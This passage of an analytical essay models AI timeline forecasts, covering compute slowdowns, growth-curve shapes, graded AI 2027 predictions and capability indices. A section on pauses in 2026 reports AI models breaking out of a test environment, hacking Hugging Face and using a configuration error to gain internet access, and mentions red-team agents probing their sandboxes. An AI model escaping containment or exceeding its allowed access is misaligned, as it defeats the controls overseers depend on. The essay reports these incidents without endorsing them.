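Together, the revisions moved the late dates far more than the early ones. In the time-horizon model, the 10th percentile moved by six months, from October 2025 to April 2026, and the median moved by 18 months. The 90th percentile moved by 13 years, from 2039 to 2052. The table gives only medians, so readers can't tell which revisions caused the 13-year shift.

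### Why one model finds months and another finds years

Whitfill and colleagues estimated that slower compute growth would delay some milestones by as much as seven years. That seems hard to reconcile with a two-month entry in Lifland's table, even allowing for the difference between revising a slowdown and removing it.

Much of the gap comes from the milestones and their dates. Whitfill and colleagues extended a seven-month doubling time, so their harder milestones arrived well after compute growth had slowed. The AI 2027 forecast started from a doubling time of 4.5 months, which put much of its probability before the slowdown in 2029.

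The models also disagree about whether AI can make up for missing compute. In the original AI 2027 model, the pace of progress is the average of a compute part and an algorithm part, each equal to 1 in 2024. AI labour raises only the algorithm part. The table shows what happens if compute growth halves when the milestone is still twelve months of progress away, measured at the 2024 pace. (It leaves out the separate slowdown in human research.)

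| Model | Pace before | Pace after | Extra wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, no help from AI | 1 | 0.75 | 4 months |
| AI 2027, AI triples algorithmic progress | 2 | 1.75 | Under 1 month |
| AI 2027, AI multiplies it by 8.5 | 4.75 | 4.5 | About 4 days |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 1 | 0.5 | 12 months |

The last AI 2027 row shows the extreme case because it uses Lifland's median multiplier for the superhuman coder itself. In the AI 2027 model, compute matters less as AI gets closer to that milestone, whereas in Whitfill and colleagues' model all progress depends on compute.

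Neither assumption looks right, because the first leaves out the compute that AI researchers need for experiments and the second leaves out AI labour. The later AI Futures Model includes both and is probably a better guide. But its one-year shift for slower growth in compute and staff also comes from revising a projection, and it combines the effects of chips and hiring.

### The shape of the growth curve

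All of this takes the underlying growth curve as given. titotal, the blogger whose criticisms led to corrections in the AI 2027 model, argued that the curve was the model's weakest point. The results depended heavily on the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon might take 10% less time than the last, and titotal saw little evidence for that curve over any other. Two curves with three parameters each fitted METR's data about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other reached only a few months.

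The shape matters partly because it determines how much the two slowdowns move the forecast. Lifland starts from a 15-minute horizon in March 2025 and uses a doubling time of 4.5 months. Reaching his target of ten years of work takes a little over 16 doublings. Using these values and leaving out AI's help with research, the table shows what each slowdown would add.

| Each doubling takes | Arrival | Added if the pace halves in January 2029 | Added if the target is two doublings further away |
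|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | April 2028 | Nothing | 1.5 months |
| The same time | April 2031 | 27 months | 9 months |
| 10% more time than the last | Early 2039 | 10 years | 45 months |

On the accelerating curve, neither slowdown changes the forecast enough to justify much modelling effort, but both push the forecast date much later if each doubling takes longer than the last. Two forecasters who agree completely about compute and engineering could therefore still disagree about how much either matters, because they assume different curves.

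The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* accepts that many curves fit the past data and that the project's thinking about acceleration was underdeveloped when the project published the forecast. But it concludes that the 45% weight on acceleration was too low. Its main argument is that an AI much better than people at coding would succeed on tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. If such an AI needs only finite effective compute, the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially at some point. The response also suggests that long horizons might be easier to double because very long tasks draw mostly on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes.

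The argument from infinity is fairly convincing about the end of the curve, but it gives little indication of when the acceleration begins. Growth could stay close to exponential until just before the end, which the response describes as possible but less likely. Lifland guessed that acceleration becomes substantial for tasks that take weeks to months. When he compared this guess with the formula, he found the formula too aggressive at short horizons, but he kept it because he had no better one that was equally simple.

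titotal also pointed out something odd in the formula. If the present doubling time is $t_1$ and each doubling takes $d$ times as long as the one before, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

$$t_1 + t_1 d + t_1 d^2 + \dots = \frac{t_1}{1-d}.$$

With $t_1 = 4.5$ months and $d = 0.9$, this gives the 45-month limit mentioned earlier. The formula doesn't include the present time horizon, so the horizon would become infinite on the same date even if today's AI could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks instead of 15-minute ones.

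The response argues that anyone who changes the present horizon should also change the doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a less capable AI must be on an earlier, slower part of the curve. With both inputs changed, starting from 15 nanoseconds would add about 160 years to the forecast. This is a good defence of the curve, but it also shows why varying one input at a time can mislead. A modeller who lowered only the starting horizon would wrongly conclude that it barely matters.

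The formula is also sensitive to small changes in $d$. The project later moved its central value from 0.9 to 0.92, which by itself extends the 45 months to 56. The response rejects 0.7 because that curve fits the past data badly when extended backwards. But those data are too noisy to distinguish 0.9 from 0.92, and it is hard to see what other evidence could.

Acceleration matters less in the benchmarks-and-gaps model because that model uses the time-horizon trend for only part of its forecast. AI's help with research matters in both models. titotal noted that leaving it out made Lifland's median in the original gaps model about four years later, although the coding error described earlier had inflated AI's contribution.

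### The shape in later models

The project's later model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), still includes acceleration. It lists three factors that change the time-horizon trend. Slower growth in compute, staff and other inputs slows the trend. AI's help with research speeds it up, as does any tendency for longer horizons to be easier to double. A forecast that includes only the slowdown will predict too late a date if either of the other two factors is strong.

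According to Kwa's METR note, changing the assumption about acceleration can move this model's forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. One user who set $d$ to 1, which makes growth exponential in effective compute, got 2042. Comparing the full 21-year shift with the one-year delay from slower projected growth in inputs understates the slowdown's relative effect, because the 21 years come from moving a parameter across a wide range and the one year comes from replacing one projection with another. A fair comparison would vary the compute path over an equally wide range.

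Changing ordinary growth rates can also move a forecast by roughly a decade, even if no curve changes shape. Davidson's older Full Takeoff Model originally put artificial general intelligence in 2040. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that compute and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson expected, and that updating the model for this brings its median forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

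Because of this sensitivity, Kwa left time horizons out of his model. He thinks they are too poorly defined to estimate the acceleration precisely, and that rough estimates of how much AI speeds up research would give narrower ranges. The AI Futures Project similarly found that its 2026 switch to coding uplift made the forecast depend much less on acceleration, though it still expects some acceleration in uplift. However, the starting point is less certain because estimates of current uplift vary widely.

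A modeller who keeps the time-horizon curve should report each slowdown's effect separately for each shape of the curve. Lifland's original weights were 45% on acceleration, 45% on steady doublings and 10% on lengthening ones. With those weights and the figures in the table above, halving the pace in 2029 adds about two years to the forecast on average. Half of that average comes from the 10% of cases where doublings lengthen, and in almost half of all cases the slowdown adds nothing.

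## Telling from new evidence which slowdown is happening

When AI progress falls behind a forecast, the forecaster has to find the cause before revising the date, because different causes delay it by different amounts. Separate records of compute, test scores and practical use can narrow down the possible causes.

| Cause | Compute | Test scores | Practical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering delay | On trend | On trend | Behind |
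| Compute grows more slowly | Below trend | Below trend, after a lag | Below trend, after a longer lag |
| Each increase in compute brings less | On trend | Below trend | Below trend |
| Deliberate pause | Chips keep arriving, but training stops | New scores stop, then resume | New releases stop, then resume |

These signs can mislead. Algorithms keep improving for a year or more after compute growth slows, so normal test scores don't rule out a compute slowdown that has already begun. AI that helps with research can hide a slowdown for longer. An engineering delay can also look like diminishing returns. If engineers can't get a larger training run to work, or can't collect enough data for it, test scores fall below trend while compute stays on trend.

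The timing of several milestones can help distinguish a fixed delay from slower progress. If every stage of a forecast arrives four months late, a fixed delay is enough to explain it. If the stages arrive two, four and then six months late, progress is probably slower than the forecast assumed.

### How AI 2027's predictions turned out

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. It scores each measure by how fast it moved relative to the prediction, so 0.5 means half the predicted pace. The average score across categories of prediction was about 0.65, but the categories differed a great deal.

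| Measure | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Compute | Mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest training run |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the April 2025 model |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 74.5%, against a prediction of 85% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | About $20 billion, against $18 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation | Reached $500 billion by October, against June |
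| Effect of AI on research speed | Well behind |

The individual measures don't suggest diminishing returns, even though compute was on pace with AI 2027 and results overall were at 65% of its pace. The time horizon was on pace. (It was at only 0.66 of the pace in the graph published with AI 2027, but that graph contained an error.) Revenue was slightly ahead. Research speed scored only 17%, mainly because the graders had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025, as one of them explained in a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts. AI 2027 also predicted that progress would accelerate, so AI could fall behind the scenario without slowing down.

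The exception for the largest training run matters because a company's total compute can stay on trend while its largest run does not. The graders' best guess was that no leading company had trained a substantially larger model than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but they were very unsure.

The average also depends on how the graders weight the predictions. Counting each prediction equally raises the mean from about 65% to 75%, because seven of the 15 concern compute. The AI Futures Project prefers to average the categories, because it is less sure what a given amount of compute can achieve than how much compute there will be. Both averages combine compute, which is an input, with the results it helps produce, so neither can be used to tell what caused a shortfall.

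### Adding a slowdown to the projection

AI 2027 placed its takeoff, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence, in 2027, about 21 to 33 months after the scenario came out. At 65% of the pace, that becomes about 32 to 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

This projection assumes that the pace of 2025 continues, but the AI Futures Project expects training compute and research staff to grow more slowly. To account for this, it first set the parameters of its AI Futures Model so that, without the slowdown, the takeoff would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. Adding the slowdown moved the start to mid-2028 and the end to mid-2030. The end moved by about a year, compared with roughly half a year for the start, because more of the progress towards superintelligence has to happen after growth slows.

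Setting the parameters first keeps the expected slowdown separate from the 2025 shortfall. Compute was mostly on pace that year, so the grades give little support for slower growth, and the case for it depends on forecasts of money, chips and hiring. The model also leaves out AI that speeds up chip design, which would shorten the takeoff.

By August the estimated pace had risen to roughly 70–90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), which calculated that a pace of 75% would bring an automated coder in mid-2027. Some of the rise may come from a change in which predictions were graded. The update dropped the compute predictions for late 2025 and the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the poor result on SWE-bench Verified.

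Kokotajlo had already moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), which followed METR's study of Anthropic, that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario had looked far too optimistic on that measure at the start of the year. The 65% figure was a useful summary of 2025 but weak evidence that anything had slowed.

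### What a steady capability index shows

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one number, so it can keep rising after AI has mastered some of them. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Naam cites a rule of thumb that each five-point rise goes with a doubling of the 80% time horizon, so 15 points a year would mean a doubling every four months.

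The index is therefore good evidence that neither kind of scaling slowdown had lowered test results much by September 2026, but it doesn't show whether compute growth had slowed. In the AI Futures Model, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed number of points, and effective compute includes better algorithms. If compute growth slowed while AI helped researchers find better algorithms faster, the index could keep rising at the same rate.

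A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake and miss a fall in returns to compute. If laboratories increase their spending faster than before and the index only keeps its old pace, each increase in compute is probably bringing less progress. The forecaster therefore has to compare the index with growth in inputs as well as with its past trend.

Estimates of a company's pace can change when its internal models are counted along with its public ones. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that one could argue from public models alone that Anthropic made one jump with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. When the unreleased models are included, recent progress is about 1.9 times as fast as before.

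But a company can accelerate by catching up to the frontier without advancing it, and Naam thinks much of Anthropic's public acceleration was catching up. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of that acceleration.

The index can't show how much engineering work remains after a model does well on tests. For that, forecasters need evidence from practical use.

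### Practical use behind test scores

Naam uses internal data from Google and OpenAI. AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks that take a human about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolations from benchmarks give task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling. This fits an engineering delay, which produces good scores but a long lag in practice. But METR times people who are new to the work, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. With the full factor of ten, the gap shrinks to 3.3-fold, which is 1.7 doublings or about seven months.

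The size of the gap is therefore weak evidence about the length of the engineering delay. Changes in the gap are more informative, if the company keeps measuring it the same way.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses an AI Digest survey in which people forecast AI progress during 2025. Respondents expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also predicted only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned. An engineering delay would produce almost the reverse pattern, with strong scores and weak revenue. Still, high revenue doesn't rule out an engineering delay, because customers may pay a lot for AI that helps programmers long before it can replace them.

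### The 2023 forecasters look back

In later comments on the 2023 dialogue, Cotra described similarly mixed evidence. AI had improved on agent tasks of a few hours almost twice as fast as she expected, apparently with only a moderate lag before people could use it for real work. This shortened her forecast a lot. But people who weren't programmers used AI less than she had expected. She had thought an assistant that could book flights, reserve restaurants and do her shopping would arrive before AI could do one-hour coding tasks.

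The missing assistant is evidence of an engineering delay for a milestone that covers most remote jobs, but it matters much less for a superhuman coder. Cotra said her forecast would have been as short as Kokotajlo's if she had seen both the assistants and the faster benchmark progress. Kokotajlo gave the missing assistants almost no weight because he didn't think they had to come before more powerful AI.

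During the dialogue, Kokotajlo wrote a scenario with dated stages. It began with a larger model in early 2024 that could use a mouse and keyboard, followed by a version trained to work as an agent later that year. He later found that several stages had happened a few months late, but stressed that the scenario was a thought experiment and faster than his median forecast. The late stages are therefore little reason to add an engineering delay to his median.

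Another sign he had noticed at the end of 2024 was that agents were doing better on benchmarks than he had expected, but large new models were arriving more slowly, apparently because of a shortage of data. It looks like one way of using compute was giving diminishing returns, and progress in another way made up for it.

Forecasters can learn more from events if they agree beforehand on what the events would mean. Kokotajlo and Erdil, for example, agreed on a test after the dialogue. Kokotajlo thought that within four years AI would probably be able to program his machine-learning experiments, leaving him to design them and interpret the results. Erdil thought this probably wouldn't happen within 15 years.

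Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* applies the same idea to a company's forecast. Greenblatt compressed the AI 2027 timeline to 60% of its length to work out what progress to expect before the "powerful AI" that Anthropic predicted by early 2027. On that schedule, AI would usually succeed at day-long engineering tasks in March 2026, two-week tasks in June and tasks of many months in September. OpenAI's agents were far behind that schedule in October, completing only about half of its two-to-four-hour tasks, though Anthropic's agents might have done better.

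A missed prediction should change a forecast only to the extent that competing views gave the prediction different probabilities. Greenblatt interpreted Anthropic's claim as giving its prediction a 50% chance of coming true, while he gave it 6%. Someone who trusted both views equally would lower the weight on Anthropic's view from 50% to 35% if the prediction failed, but raise it to 89% if it came true.

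### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Anthropic also halted outside cybersecurity evaluations that summer and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

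OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, fixed the flaws the agents found and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI didn't disclose the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so outsiders could have believed for three weeks that training was still paused.

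A longer pause could easily look like diminishing returns, because the company would keep receiving chips while its results did not improve. If the company had finished a model but held it back, the delay could look like ordinary engineering work. The 2026 pauses were too short to cause much confusion. Even if they had stopped all progress at OpenAI, two weeks and 11 days would have set the company back by about one point on Epoch AI's index.

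The security work may slow research for longer than the pauses. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had required substantial engineering and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A forecaster should count that work as an engineering delay, even though it began with a deliberate pause.

Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown should leave out pauses. But thezvi points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that collective action by laboratories or governments would delay the actual date. Such action also becomes more likely as AI gets closer to a dangerous milestone. In November, Lifland and colleagues called for a pause because they expected AI to reach that milestone so soon.

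### Revising the forecast after a delay

In the worked example, a two-unit gap and a halving of the pace after year 4 give a median wait of 9.24 years. Suppose that after one year AI is half a unit behind schedule in practical work. The table shows how each possible cause would change the forecast, with waits still counted from the original start.

| Cause | Revision | New median wait |
|---|---|---|
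| The engineering is harder than expected | Raise the gap from 2 to 2.5 units | 10.24 years |
| Scaling has already slowed | Move the start of the slowdown from year 4 to year 0 | 13.24 years |
| Laboratories paused for six months | Remove half a unit of progress from the first year | 10.24 years |

The six-month pause causes a one-year delay, because the field misses half a unit of progress at full speed and has to make it up at half speed. If the pause also postpones the slowdown by six months, the median is 9.74 years.

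Suppose the forecaster can rule out a pause and considers an engineering delay and an early slowdown equally likely. Averaging the chances of arrival under the two gives a median of 11.8 years. The forecaster then learns that test scores stayed on trend, which is, say, four times as likely under an engineering delay as under an early slowdown. The probability of an engineering delay rises to 80%, and the median falls to 10.9 years.

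This observation gives the forecaster no reason to change their estimate of how deep the slowdown will be. The slowdown's estimated start date might need a small change if late products were hurting revenue and making investors cautious. But revenue in 2025 was ahead of AI 2027's prediction, so that year's practical delays gave little reason to expect spending to end earlier.

In a full simulation, the forecaster can make these revisions together by keeping only the runs that fit the new evidence. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues kept the runs of the AI Futures Model in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by that month. Among those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the median date moved later, because this ruled out many of the runs in which the speed-up was growing fastest.

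This method works poorly when the evidence is very surprising. Even the most aggressive version of the model had assigned less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November, so the remaining runs came from the tail of its forecast. Lifland and colleagues looked for why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. When a model's forecast is that far off, the forecaster should give some weight to simpler extrapolations like these, because the model's structure may be wrong as well as its inputs.
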